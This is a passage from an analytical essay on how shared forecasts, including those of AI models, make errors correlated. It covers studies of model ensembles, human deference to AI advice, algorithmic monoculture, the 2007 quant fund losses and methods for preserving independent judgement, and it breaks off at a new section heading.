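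Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters' errors, but a fair comparison would need human forecasts on the same 568 questions, because chance in the outcomes would also make two people's errors more correlated. He calculates that the three models are worth approximately 1.3 independent ones, but the standard formula for the effective number gives 3/(1 + 2 × 0.77), or 1.18. With the rough corrected correlation of 0.5, it would give 1.5.

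### Models that still differ usefully

Aitchison and colleagues avoided the problem of luck by comparing forecasts with one another instead of with the outcome. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two forecasts are identical and grows as they differ more. Because it doesn't measure whether similar forecasts are similarly wrong, the researchers' scores for different teams of models matter too. All the models had evidence from the same kind of search process, and all were newer than Spiro's.

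GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 gave forecasts close to Gemini 3 Pro's, while those from Grok 4 and an open-weight model that Mantic had fine-tuned for forecasting differed more. This fits the earlier finding that Grok 4 was much harder to replace than GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro. The best combination of five forecasts included two from the fine-tuned model and one each from Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Mixing GPT-5 with Gemini 3 Pro improved the score by at most about 0.6 points over the better of the two, whereas adding the fine-tuned model improved it by about 2.7. Someone who consults two leading general-purpose models may therefore learn little from the second, but a model from another company, or one with different training, can still add useful information.

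*The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) reports that, on 202 Metaculus questions, exchanging forecasts helped different models but not copies of the same model.

In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) tested 15 models without search, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 94 questions from the prediction market Manifold that resolved after all the models' training data ended. The simple average of the 15 forecasts had a Brier score of 0.313, worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. A weighted combination fitted to 160 earlier questions scored 0.241. Models with more independent errors tended to get larger weights (a rank correlation of 0.48), while a model's accuracy was almost uncorrelated with its weight (−0.08). Nine of the 15 models had negative weights, so a higher forecast from any of them lowered the combined forecast.

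These results fit the theory that a weak forecaster can deserve weight if its errors differ enough from those of other forecasters, but the evidence is fragile. With only 15 models, a rank correlation of 0.48 is just short of statistical significance at the 5% level, and a score of 0.241 is barely better than answering 50% to everything.

Douven's study is more informative about leaked outcomes. On a set of 208 questions that included many from before the models' training data ended, the average of the five small models had a Brier score 36% higher (worse) than the average of the ten large commercial models. On the 94 questions free of this problem, the gap was 9%, and Claude Opus 4.6 fell from second place to ninth. Any study that tests models on old questions, as Spiro's did, may partly measure what they remember.

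### Metaculus forecasts before and after ChatGPT

Spiro also looked for signs that people had adopted AI models' errors. He found 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. For each, he compared the last community prediction before November 2022 with the first one after January 2023 to see whether the community had moved towards the average forecast of his three models.

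The community prediction had moved towards the AI forecast on average, but this could happen without any influence, because people who follow the news and good models both move towards the truth. Spiro separated the two explanations with a regression that predicts the change in the community prediction from its earlier distances to the outcome and to the AI forecast. The coefficient on the AI forecast was 0.023, meaning that the community moved 2.3% of the way towards the models beyond what its movement towards the outcome explained. This was not statistically significant (p = 0.36, 95% confidence interval −0.027 to 0.073).

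The result is fairly strong evidence that the community did not move a large part of the way towards these AI forecasts, but weak evidence that it did not move at all. If the true coefficient were 0.023, a study of this size would detect it only 23% of the time. Spiro suggests that about 500 questions would be enough to detect such an effect reliably, but his standard errors imply that detecting it 80% of the time would take about 1,300.

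A more basic problem is that Spiro collected the AI forecasts in 2025. Nobody on Metaculus in early 2023 could have consulted GPT-4o or the other two models, so the test works only if the first version of ChatGPT would have given similar answers. The test also allowed just two months for people to adopt ChatGPT. The community was far more accurate than the models, so its members had little reason to defer to them. Today's systems are much better, so forecasters now have more reason to defer.

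Spiro's third study calculated how far the models and the Metaculus community had overestimated or underestimated the chance of events in each of five subjects: economics, geopolitics, health, society and technology. The correlation between the models' pattern of error and the community's fell from 0.87 before ChatGPT's release to −0.28 after it. If people had been copying AI models, the two patterns should have become more alike.

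He infers that the models inherited their biases from people, whose writing they learned from. In that case, someone who asks a model to check a biased opinion may get the same bias back with added authority. His inference is plausible, but it rests on only five subject areas. The correlation of 0.87 just misses statistical significance (p = 0.053) and depends heavily on technology, where both people and models overestimated by 25 points, a figure based on 16 earlier questions. Without technology, the correlation is 0.55.

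Luck may have affected this comparison too. If several technology projects happened to fail, everyone who forecast them would appear too optimistic, whether or not they had copied each other. Spiro compares both periods with a single pattern of AI errors, and 77% of his questions come from the earlier period. The AI pattern therefore reflects chance outcomes from the earlier period more than those from the later one, which alone could make it look more like the earlier human pattern. The later period has only six questions about health and eight about technology. The two correlations did not differ significantly (p = 0.92), so the apparent fall after ChatGPT may well be noise.

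### How much weight people give to AI advice

Experiments can measure deference more directly by asking people for a forecast, showing them advice and letting them revise. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) did this with 69 participants. It estimated w, from the weighted average used for the ministry's analyst, at 0.65 for advice from a company's AI system and 0.55 for advice from either a personal AI assistant or a human expert. The confidence intervals are wide (0.42 to 0.79 for the company's system), so the experiment doesn't show that people trust AI more than experts.

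When participants saw both AI recommendations, they gave a weight of 0.37 to the company's system, 0.28 to the personal assistant and 0.35 to their own forecast. They had also given their own forecast 0.35 when they saw only the company's system. Adding the personal assistant therefore mostly reduced the weight they gave to the company's system, which is sensible if the two systems share many of their errors.

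Weights of this size can make the average forecast less accurate. In the example of the hundred grain importers and a published forecast with an error variance of 4, a weight of 0.55 cuts each importer's error variance from 100 to 21.5 but raises the error variance of their average from 1 to 1.41. The participants may behave differently when more than a small payment depends on the forecast.

People also respond to agreement among AI systems. In the experiments in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants made predictions about income, reoffending and dating after seeing advice from one, three or five AIs. When all five agreed, the AIs were usually right, and participants did well by following them. The advice still improved people's accuracy when four of the five agreed, but made no significant difference when the AIs split three to two. Relying on agreement is reasonable as long as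 people don't overestimate how reliable it is. When Kohli's nine models all agreed, they were wrong on 9% of items, compared with about 0.02% expected if the models were independent.

### What AI help does to the pooled forecast

The most relevant randomised trial, *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), predates today's models by about three years. Schoenegger, Park and colleagues recruited people online in November 2023 and analysed the answers of 991. Each person forecast six numbers for the end of the year, such as how many refugees and migrants would reach Europe by sea in December and how many roubles a dollar would buy.

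Every participant could talk to an AI assistant, so the trial doesn't measure the effect of having one compared with having none. One group's assistant was GPT-4-Turbo, instructed to reason like a superforecaster. A second group had the same model, instructed to be overconfident and to ignore base rates (how often similar things have happened before). The control group had a weaker, older model, instructed not to make forecasts.

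The GPT-4-Turbo assistant with good instructions cut individuals' average error by 24%, and the one with bad instructions cut it by 28%. Schoenegger and colleagues also calculated a pooled error for each group from its median forecasts. The table gives the individual and pooled errors in units of the control group's standard deviation.

| Assistant | Individual error, all questions | Pooled error, all questions | Individual error, without Bitcoin | Pooled error, without Bitcoin |
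|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model, no forecasts | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, good instructions | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, bad instructions | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.28 |

One question, about the Bitcoin network's hash rate, distorted the results. The hash rate measures computing power and is in the hundreds of millions in the question's units. Many people seem to have entered something like the price of a bitcoin, so their guesses were far too low. The badly instructed assistant tended to give high numbers, which happened to help on this question.

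Without this question, the badly instructed assistant reduced the average person's error by about 30% but nearly doubled the pooled error, from 0.15 to 0.28. When the researchers asked it for forecasts directly, its answers were too high on every question, by between 13% and 471%. People who followed it avoided wild guesses but tended to err in the same direction, so taking the median cancelled less of their error. The pooled error was 78% smaller than the individual error in the control group, but only 40% smaller in the group that used this assistant.

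One would expect this pattern if individually useful advice spreads a common error. The well-instructed assistant, however, reduced both individual and pooled error. So AI advice doesn't necessarily damage a pooled forecast, even if it makes people's answers more alike, and much depends on how accurate the advice is.

Schoenegger and colleagues, however, left out the Bitcoin question after seeing the data, and with it included, the badly instructed assistant gave the best pooled result. Five or six questions are also too few to show how often each outcome would occur. The paper's description of the pooled score is ambiguous too. It could mean the median person's error rather than the error of the median forecast, and the table would then be much weaker evidence about pooling. The researchers concluded only that AI help doesn't consistently make pooled forecasts worse.

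*Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) cites another study in which AI advice made individuals more accurate but harmed the wisdom of the crowd. A medical trial, reported in *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), had a more encouraging result. He, Li and colleagues taught 576 medical novices at a Chinese teaching hospital to diagnose lung cancer from scans, and measured both their accuracy and how often they made the same errors. A scan has a right answer, so luck is much less of a problem than in forecasting.

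In one experiment, novices had an AI system's help during training, while making diagnoses, at both stages or at neither. Help during training made them more accurate later, with or without the AI. But it led them to make the same errors more often than help during diagnosis did, which limited what a hospital could gain by pooling their judgements. In a second experiment, novices who had used the AI for an earlier round of diagnoses did better when they worked alone and made the same errors less often.

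AI help can therefore make people's errors either more independent or more alike. Errors may become more independent because beginners often share misconceptions. If an AI system corrects a mistake that nearly all of them make, the remaining errors may mostly differ from person to person. Experienced forecasters who start with different evidence gain less from this, and they have more independence to lose.

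The assistants in Schoenegger and colleagues' trial couldn't search the internet, and the best current systems forecast about as well as superforecasters. A more accurate assistant should help the pooled forecast by reducing the error its users share, but it also gives them more reason to copy its answer. It is therefore hard to predict how the balance between these effects has changed since the trial.

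## What follows when many institutions act on the same forecast

A forecaster's accuracy is an average over many occasions, so it doesn't show how many of the people who rely on the forecaster will be wrong at once. Suppose a hundred regional health authorities each forecast whether they will need extra hospital beds next winter, and each has a 5% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, an average of five are wrong each winter, and the chance that more than twenty are wrong is about 1 in 48 million. If all hundred use one source that is wrong 5% of the time, the average is still five, but all of them are wrong in about one winter out of twenty and none are wrong in the others.

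### When it matters that errors coincide

If each mistake does the same harm regardless of how many others occur, the total harm over many winters is the same whether authorities share one forecast or use separate, equally accurate ones. This is roughly true when authorities waste money on beds nobody needs. But when many authorities run short of beds at once, they can't help one another, so the harm grows faster than the number of mistakes. The grain importers who all relied on one harvest forecast had the same problem.

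Say the total cost is the square of the number of mistaken authorities, so that one mistake costs 1 and ten cost 100. With n authorities, an error probability of p and an error correlation of r, the expected cost is

np(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)r) + (np)².

| Error correlation r | Expected number wrong | Standard deviation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2.2 | 30 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 9.9 | 124 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 15.5 | 265 |
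| 1 | 5 | 21.8 | 500 |

Even a correlation of 0.2 between forecast errors makes the expected loss four times as high. A single shared source would have to be wrong only 0.3% of the time to do as well as a hundred independent forecasts that are each wrong 5% of the time.

Shared errors also matter more when a decision is irreversible. If five seed banks out of a hundred throw away a variety because they expect nobody to need it, the other ninety-five can replace it, but if all hundred do, the variety is lost. Mistakes that everyone makes are harder to notice, because no institution has chosen differently and got better results.

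Shared errors are sometimes better than independent ones. Suppose a hundred border posts have to keep out a plant disease, each fails 5% of the time, and one failure is enough to let the disease in. It gets in 99.4% of the time if the posts fail independently, but only 5% of the time if they rely on one source and all fail together. Acting alike can also be useful in itself. Air traffic controllers in neighbouring regions may route planes around a storm more safely if they use the same forecast, even a slightly worse one.

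### How a better algorithm can leave both firms worse off

Sharing a source changes how errors are spread. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that it can also make the average decision worse, even if the shared source is more accurate than the ones it replaces.

In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. A firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluators, whose errors are independent of the other firm's, or use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

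For example, suppose three candidates are worth 100, 50 and 0 to either firm. The firms' own evaluators rank the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm 60% of the time. The table shows the expected value of each firm's hire under the Mallows model, one of the standard models of ranking errors that Kleinberg and Raghavan use. In this model, each pair of candidates in the wrong order divides a ranking's probability by a fixed factor, here 2 for the evaluators and 2.19 for the algorithm.

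| Choice of ranking | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Both use their own evaluators | 62.1 | 62.1 |
| Only A uses the algorithm | 63.9 | 61.4 |
| Both use the algorithm | 61.9 | 61.9 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other firm does, so both use it and end up with 61.9 instead of 62.1. If their shared ranking wrongly puts the best candidate last, neither firm hires her, whereas if they rank separately, the firm that hires second might still hire her. Neither firm hires the best candidate 12.6% of the time with the algorithm and 11.6% of the time with their own evaluators.

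Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that under the Mallows model, however good the firms' evaluators are, some more accurate algorithm has this effect. But the algorithm can't be much more accurate. In the example, the effect occurs only if the algorithm ranks the best candidate first between about 59.3% and 60.5% of the time, and above that range both firms gain from sharing it. The loss is about 4% in one of the paper's own examples, which uses a different model of errors. Under another standard model, sharing the algorithm makes no difference. Kleinberg and Raghavan point out that a small, steady loss could be hard to notice because it can happen without any unusual event.

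Later work mostly suggests that the damage is limited. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounds the loss in a hiring market of this type and concludes that monoculture there doesn't seem to pose a "grave risk" to overall welfare. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) finds that firms can do much better if they respond strategically to the shared ranking instead of all interviewing its top candidates.

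The result also depends on what information the shared algorithm uses. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) simulated hiring from 1,000 candidates. When all firms used one ranking that was no better than a single firm's, they hired weaker candidates than when they ranked separately. But a shared ranking based on the average of all the firms' estimates did best. An aggregated forecast is like this average as long as its contributors still supply their own estimates. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that pooling estimates is always practical, since collecting every hiring manager's opinion would leave the algorithm saving little work.

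### Shared components and uniform outcomes

Institutions can make the same mistakes without using the same system. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) proposed that when decision-makers share components, such as training data or a model, their outcomes become more uniform, so that the same people get bad results from all of them. On standard tests of algorithmic fairness, sharing training data reliably made outcomes more uniform, and the effect was generally stronger for individuals than for groups. Results were mixed for foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that developers adapt to particular tasks, and they varied significantly with the method of adaptation.

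The effect on individuals can be large. If five lenders each wrongly reject 20% of good applicants and their errors are independent, all five reject about 1 good applicant in 3,000. If their errors are identical, all five reject 1 in 5.

Hedden and Raghavan object that this reasoning assumes the lenders make fewer loans in total when their errors are identical. If the number of jobs or loans is fixed, a shared algorithm changes who misses out but not how many people do. This is a good objection for jobs, because two firms can't hire the same person, but it is weaker where institutions can all choose the same recipient. If ten aid agencies use one famine forecast, they may all send food to the same region and none to a region the forecast misses.

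### The hedge fund losses of August 2007

In August 2007, a group of hedge funds that traded shares using statistical models suffered heavy losses within a few days. The funds bought shares that their models rated as cheap and bet against those rated as expensive. *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) suggests that the losses began when some funds suddenly closed their positions, probably because they had to. This lowered the prices of shares that other funds owned and raised the prices of shares they were betting against. Those funds lost money and closed positions too, which moved prices further. Most of the selling took place from 7 to 9 August. Much of the price movement reversed on the 10th, but some funds had already collapsed.

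Khandani and Lo had to infer much of this from simulated portfolios. In a second paper with the same main title (2011), they added transaction data and dated earlier waves of selling to a 45-minute period on the morning of 1 August and to 6 August. They call their explanation a conjecture.

The partial recovery suggests that the models' forecasts were not the main problem. Khandani and Lo found no sign that the strategies had permanently stopped working, but the funds held such similar positions that when one fund sold, they all lost money. Institutions can therefore lose money together by acting on the same forecast even if the forecast is right.

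In the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, many investors relied on credit ratings that were wrong. Moody's, a major rating agency, downgraded 36,346 slices of complex securities in those two years, and nearly a third of them had carried its top rating, according to *Credit Rating Crisis* (2009).

### What regulators say about shared AI models

Financial regulators worry that AI could cause both kinds of loss. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) says an unknown error in a widely used model could lead many banks to misjudge the same risks, and compares this to the mispricing before the 2008 crisis. It also warns that AI-based trading could lead firms to hold similar positions and sell them at the same time. But it says AI could also make markets more resilient, for example by improving firms' risk management or helping fund managers tailor investments to each client.

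The European Systemic Risk Board's scientific committee (ESRB, 2025) lists "model uniformity" among the features of AI that could worsen systemic risk, but ranks the difficulty of monitoring AI and the small number of providers higher. According to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026), a European Central Bank paper published that November found that institutions could face shared risks even if they used AI for different tasks.

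These are mostly warnings about what could happen. In April 2026, Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden wrote that financial firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that would pose systemic risk, but that the risks were likely to increase, potentially rapidly. Her *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026) adds that the Bank is working on simulations to learn when AI trading agents would herd.

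One set of simulations suggests that the type of AI matters. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with Q-learning programs, which learn by trial and error to choose the actions that bring the most reward. The Q-learning programs coordinated closely but were prone to something like extreme bank runs. The language models were less prone to runs, and their behaviour was varied and unpredictable. Institutions that use language models therefore won't necessarily act alike, although models from different companies often make the same mistakes on test questions.

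### Whether a common forecast makes errors easier to find

A shared forecast can be easier to correct than many private ones. Hedden and Raghavan make this point about discrimination in hiring. If every firm uses the same algorithm, investigators can trace unfair outcomes to its ranking, whereas outcomes under many algorithms depend on how they all interact.

One advantage of a shared forecasting source is that it builds up a record faster, so its errors can be detected sooner. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance to events that happen 20% of the time. About 70 resolved questions give roughly an 80% chance of detecting the error. An institution that makes 20 such forecasts a year needs three and a half years to collect that many. If a hundred institutions each send their 20 questions to one public source, and the questions are all different and resolve quickly, the source has enough outcomes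 in about two weeks and can then correct the error for all of them at once.

This advantage disappears if nobody knows that the institutions share a source, since their agreement then looks like confirmation. In *Scaling Sameness*, the Australian research organisation Gradient Institute warns of this danger with AI agents. Institutions may not know what their systems have in common. About half of respondents to the Bank of England's 2024 survey said they only partially understood the AI technologies they used.

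Competition can also expose errors. Hedden and Raghavan argue that if all of a firm's rivals rely on one algorithm, the firm can profit by finding good candidates whom the algorithm overlooks. This works best when the reward comes soon, since an investor who correctly bets against a shared forecast for 2070 may wait decades to be paid.

### Long-run questions

Suppose a hundred water authorities plan their reservoirs for 2070 using the same rainfall forecast. The forecast assumes constant rainfall, but rainfall is declining by 0.5% a year. After one year the error is far too small to see among the ordinary differences between wet and dry years. By 2070 the forecast is about 25% too high, and all hundred authorities may have built the wrong reservoirs. A shared source can have an excellent record on questions that resolve within a year and still be badly wrong about the distant future.

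Some questions never resolve. If every country vaccinates because of a forecast of how many people would otherwise die, nobody will observe how many would have died. The question of whether people will ever settle on Mars can resolve only if the answer is yes. Even when long-run forecasts do resolve, they may together provide less evidence than they appear to, because many of them depend on the same few trends.

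If the authorities used different forecasts, some would build larger reservoirs than others, and a run of dry years would show which plans worked better long before 2070. Hedden and Raghavan's simulations illustrate the value of this variety. In one, 1,000 people chose in turn between two options with unknown success rates, each picking the option with the better record so far. The combined results were more likely to point to the worse option when everyone saw the same record than when people were split into groups and saw only their own group's results. With a shared record, a few unlucky results could lead everyone to abandon the better option, as in Zollman's model of scientists.

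People in this simulation learned the result of each choice immediately. Water authorities would wait much longer, so a shared mistake could last longer too. However, Hedden and Raghavan cite research showing that a small fraction of people who don't follow the recommendation can be enough to keep both options in use.

People can find errors in a forecast before they know the outcome. A hydrologist who reads that the forecast assumes constant rainfall can check this against past measurements decades before 2070. This is easier with one public forecast than with a hundred private ones, provided that the forecasters publish their assumptions and somebody still pays her to check them.

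## Ways to use a shared forecast and keep independent information

Suppose the hydrologist concludes that the public rainfall forecast is too high, but knows that the forecasters have a better record than she does. She has to decide what to believe and, separately, what to tell other people.

### The case for deferring and the case against

*In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis, 2017) argues that people should give their own view no more weight than that of any other equally reliable person. In its example, Adam and Beatrice are equally good at identifying trees. They have shared all their reasons, but Adam still thinks there is an 80% chance that a tree is an oak, and Beatrice thinks there is a 40% chance. An outsider who knows only this should say 60%, because he has no reason to favour either of them. Lewis thinks Adam and Beatrice should say 60% too. Adam may want to go higher because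 he finds the leaf shapes so convincing, but his 80% already includes the leaf shapes, so he would be counting them twice.

Lewis recommends that people defer almost completely to someone who knows much more than they do. For example, someone who can read an atomic clock learns nothing more about the time by also checking a sundial.

The argument works best when both people have seen the same evidence. Lewis thinks Adam and Beatrice should also meet in the middle if they can exchange only their probabilities, but that isn't necessarily right. Suppose the tree had a 50% chance of being an oak before either of them looked, and Adam then looked only at the leaves and Beatrice only at the bark. If the leaves and bark are independent evidence, multiplying their odds of 4 to 1 and 2 to 3 gives 8 to 3, or 73%.

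*Dangers of deference* (2022), a blog post, lists what can go wrong when many people defer. People who borrow an opinion don't get the reasons behind it, so they don't know how to revise it when new evidence arrives. People who are going to defer anyway have little reason to look for evidence. They may also choose whom to follow by how many followers someone already has, which makes deference reinforce itself. One commenter imagined a forecasting tournament in which everyone copies whoever looked best at the start, so the group does only as well as that one person. Another replied that "just defer less" is poor advice because the world is so complicated that people have to defer on most things.

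Lewis accepts two of these objections. The first is double-counting. Suppose Beatrice defers and now says 60%. Charlie, whose own estimate is 40%, averages it with what the other two say and gets 60%, although the three original judgements average 53%. The second is free-riding, because a community where everyone only deferred would never discover anything.

His answer to both is that people should keep two beliefs, an independent judgement ("credence by my lights") and an overall belief ("credence all things considered"). He says people should act on their overall belief but usually report their independent judgement, because that helps others aggregate. The hydrologist could then argue publicly that the forecast is wrong and still plan her own garden on the assumption that it is probably right. According to *independent impression*, an entry on the history of the idea, several people came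 up with the distinction separately.

*Tools for deferring gracefully*, a post from November 2025, recommends sharing the probability you held before deferring to others as well as the updated one, and naming the people an opinion came from. A listener who hears the same view from two colleagues can then tell whether both got it from the same expert.

### Whether people can report two beliefs

People can accept a shared view and still keep their own, at least when judging arguments. The philosophy paper *Six Roles for Inclination* describes someone who accepts that the experts are probably right, even though her own reasoning still seems correct to her. It argues that keeping track of such inclinations can make a group of inquirers more accurate.

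It is harder for people to keep their own numerical estimates separate from a forecast they have seen. In a 1974 experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people spun a wheel of fortune and then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% among those whose wheel stopped at 10 and 45% among those whose wheel stopped at 65. If a number that people know to be random can affect their estimates, an analyst who has seen a respected forecast of 60% can hardly be sure what she would have estimated without it. Lewis has a different doubt. He suspects that many people can't bear to spend years on an idea they expect to be wrong, and that people who make discoveries may need to be overconfident.

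Paying people for accuracy also discourages them from reporting their independent judgements. The ministry's analyst had an independent judgement of 30% and an overall belief of 55%. If she is paid for a low Brier score, she expects a score of 0.2475 from reporting 55% and 0.31 from reporting 30%. A good scoring rule rewards people for reporting what they really believe, which for her is 55%. Asking her for both numbers doesn't help if both are scored, because she will enter 55% twice. If only the overall belief is scored, she has no reason to think hard about her independent judgement.

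The solution is to ask the forecaster for her independent judgement before she sees the published forecast. At that point it is her best guess, so the same scoring rule rewards her for reporting it. The two-belief proposal is therefore much more practical when somebody controls when people see the forecast.

### Collecting forecasts before showing the group's

Metaculus starts many of its tournament questions with a "Hidden Period" during which nobody can see the community prediction. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains that people could otherwise get decent scores just by copying it. Scores are averages over the time a question is open, and Metaculus can decide how much of the total the Hidden Period accounts for. If it counts for everything, people who wait for the community prediction and copy it get nothing. If it counts for half, they can earn at most half of the score they would have earned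 by copying from the start, and roughly a quarter of the prize money, because prizes depend on the square of a forecaster's total score.

Copying the community prediction would otherwise earn a better score than it used to. Until March 2024, Metaculus tournament scores compared each forecast with the median of the others, so a copier scored about zero. Metaculus now compares each forecaster's score with the average score of the other forecasters. Since the community prediction beats most individuals, someone who copies it scores above that average. In a November 2023 comment on *Metaculus introduces new forecast scores, new leaderboard*, Metaculus staff acknowledged that copying also earns a high score on a separate measure that compares forecasts with chance. They mentioned a possible leaderboard that would count only each person's last forecast before the Hidden Period ends.

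A common deadline is a simpler way to reduce copying. The *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026* ranked entrants by their forecasts as of 17 January, so copying a better forecast after that date couldn't improve anyone's rank. But entries stay independent only if entrants can't see the group's forecast before the deadline.

Blind collection prevents cascades by stopping the group's early forecasts from influencing later ones. But during a Hidden Period, forecasters can still consult the same outside source, such as a prediction market or an AI model. If most of them ask the same model, their blind forecasts will share its errors.

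The loss of accuracy is mostly temporary. While the forecast is hidden, the hundred grain importers have only their own poor estimates, but they can defer to it afterwards. The organiser gets a hundred independent estimates. Even if the published forecast is far better than their average, combining the forecast and the average with the right weights is slightly more accurate than using the forecast alone. The organiser loses accuracy only by ignoring the published forecast or giving it too little weight.

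### Paying for what a forecast adds

Another approach is to pay people for improving the group's forecast instead of for their own accuracy. The simplest rule is to remove a person's forecast, recalculate the average and pay them for the difference in Brier score. Someone who repeats the average earns nothing, because removing their forecast doesn't change it.

The rule has the side effect of rewarding exaggeration in large groups. Suppose four other forecasters average 60% and the analyst's overall belief is 55%. She earns most if the group's average ends up at 55%, so she should report 35%. That is close to her independent judgement of 30%, but with 99 other forecasters also averaging 60%, she would report 0% and still move the average only to 59.4%.

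In *Optimal incentives for collective intelligence*, Richard Mann and Dirk Helbing (2017) studied what people choose to pay attention to. In their model, an outcome depends on several factors, each person watches one of them, and the group decides by majority vote. Suppose a harvest depends on five factors, each equally likely to be good or bad. Rainfall counts for 3 points, soil and seed quality for 2 each, and pests and frost for 1 each. The harvest is good if the good factors have more points than the bad ones. Someone who watches only rainfall predicts the harvest correctly 81% of the time, compared with 69% for soil and 56% for pests.

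If people are paid for being right, they all watch rainfall and the group is right 81% of the time. If 90 people instead split into groups of 30, 20, 20, 10 and 10, each watching something different, the vote is always right, even though most individuals are right less often.

Mann and Helbing found that splitting a prize among everyone who is right, much as a market does, still leaves too many people relying on the same information. They proposed paying only people who are right when the majority is wrong. In the example, if everybody watches rainfall, nobody is paid. The first person to switch to soil is right, and so is paid, every time rainfall misleads the others, which is 19% of the time. People therefore start to spread out across different sources. In Mann and Helbing's model, this produces the best possible mix of sources.

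This scheme addresses how people divide research effort more directly than any other method here, but it would be difficult to use. It pays nobody once the group is always right, so people would need another reason to keep working. The model also assumes that people vote according to what they observed. If a question has a 70% chance of resolving yes and the majority says yes, someone who knows nothing else about it can earn the reward 30% of the time by saying no, and never by saying yes. The scheme would therefore lead many people to vote against the majority without any information to support their vote.

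If rainfall alone decided the harvest, the group would lose nothing as long as everyone watched it. Nobody would be paid for continuing to watch it or for stopping.

### Correcting for shared information

If people have already seen the same source, it is too late to collect their forecasts blind. Asa Palley and Jack Soll (2019), in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*, proposed asking each person for their own estimate and for their prediction of the others' average estimate. The answers help separate what everybody knows from what only some people know.

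Suppose an official report predicts a harvest of 60 million tonnes, and all hundred importers have read it. Each importer also has an estimate from a contact, and the contacts' estimates average 50 million, which is the true figure. The report is as reliable as one contact, so each importer gives the two equal weight. The importers' estimates then average 55 million, which is 10% too high because the report's error is in every estimate.

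Suppose an importer's estimate is 55. She knows the others have read the report but not what their contacts said. Her best guess is that their contacts also average 55, so she expects the others' estimates to average 57.5, halfway between 60 and 55. Across the group, these predictions average 57.5, which is 2.5 closer to the report's figure than the average estimate is. This gap shows which way the shared information has pulled people.

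In the simplest version of the method, the organiser moves the average away from the predictions by the size of the gap, from 55 to 52.5. If the organiser knows that people give their private information a weight of one half, they can divide the gap by that weight to get a correction of 5, which recovers the contacts' average of 50. The organiser can then add the report back as one piece of evidence among 101, for a final estimate of 50.1. They never need to know what the report predicted. Palley and Soll tested the method in several studies and found that it can significantly outperform the simple average.

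This method works less well when people defer almost completely. Suppose the website forecasts 52 million tonnes, the contacts' figures average 50 million, and the importers give the website a weight of 0.96. The importers' estimates then average 51.92 million, and their predictions of one another's estimates average 51.997 million. The correction depends on that gap of less than 0.08 million tonnes, and nobody predicts other people's answers that precisely.

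The correction also makes the estimate worse if the shared source was right. If the harvest turns out to be 60 and the contacts all missed the same late rain, the simple average is off by 5, but the fully corrected estimate is off by almost 10. The method assumes that the contacts' private errors cancel out, and a shared bias would prevent that.

### Giving AI forecasters different evidence

A developer can decide what each AI agent reads. Li and colleagues used this to test whether giving agents different evidence improves a panel's forecasts. They gave three copies of GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, up to 20 documents on each of 250 resolved Polymarket questions. All three agents received the more relevant half of the documents, and each received a third of the rest. After a first forecast, the agents read one another's arguments and any documents those arguments cited, but not one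 another's probabilities. Then they forecast again, and the researchers averaged the results.

One question was whether the singer Sabrina Carpenter would say the word "nervous" on a television show. Two agents started at 68% and 72% because she had used the word in an interview. The third started at 22% because any particular word is unlikely to come up in one appearance. After reading this argument, the other two lowered their forecasts to 28% and 24%. She didn't say it. When all three agents read everything and also shared their probabilities, the panel's final forecast was 68%.

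The table gives the Brier scores for these questions and for 231 from another benchmark, FutureX.

| What the agents read | What they exchanged | Polymarket | FutureX |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same documents | Arguments and probabilities | 0.1815 | 0.2433 |
| The same documents | Arguments only | 0.1649 | 0.2426 |
| Partly different documents | Arguments only | 0.1647 | 0.2212 |
| Nothing (always gives the share of questions that resolved yes) | Nothing | 0.1782 | 0.2290 |

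On Polymarket, hiding the probabilities accounts for almost all of the gain, and splitting the documents adds almost nothing. On FutureX, the gain came mainly from splitting the documents, and that effect was statistically significant. Li and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to the different evidence, but the Polymarket results don't support this. When they applied the same correction for overconfidence to all the methods, the gap between their panel and the ordinary debate in the first row shrank to less than 0.01 on both benchmarks and was no longer significant.

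Splitting at least reduces how much the agents read, from an estimated 22,000 tokens (pieces of words) per question in the ordinary debate to about 17,700. A single agent that forecasts once reads about 3,300.

Withholding documents can make forecasts less accurate if every agent could have read them all. In the simple model that Li and colleagues use to justify the split, each document adds its own independent error, and agents average over what they read. Splitting helps in this model when each agent can read only a fixed number of documents, but if all three can read everything, they should. With the split used in the study, the average of the agents' first forecasts would have 25% more error variance than if each agent had read everything, because the shared documents count three times as much as the others. The discussion can make up for this only if agents cite the documents that matter.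 No split helps when none of the documents contains the decisive fact. For example, none mentioned a possible trade of the American football player Jaelan Phillips, so all three agents gave a trade a low chance, but he was traded.

### Letting different models deliberate

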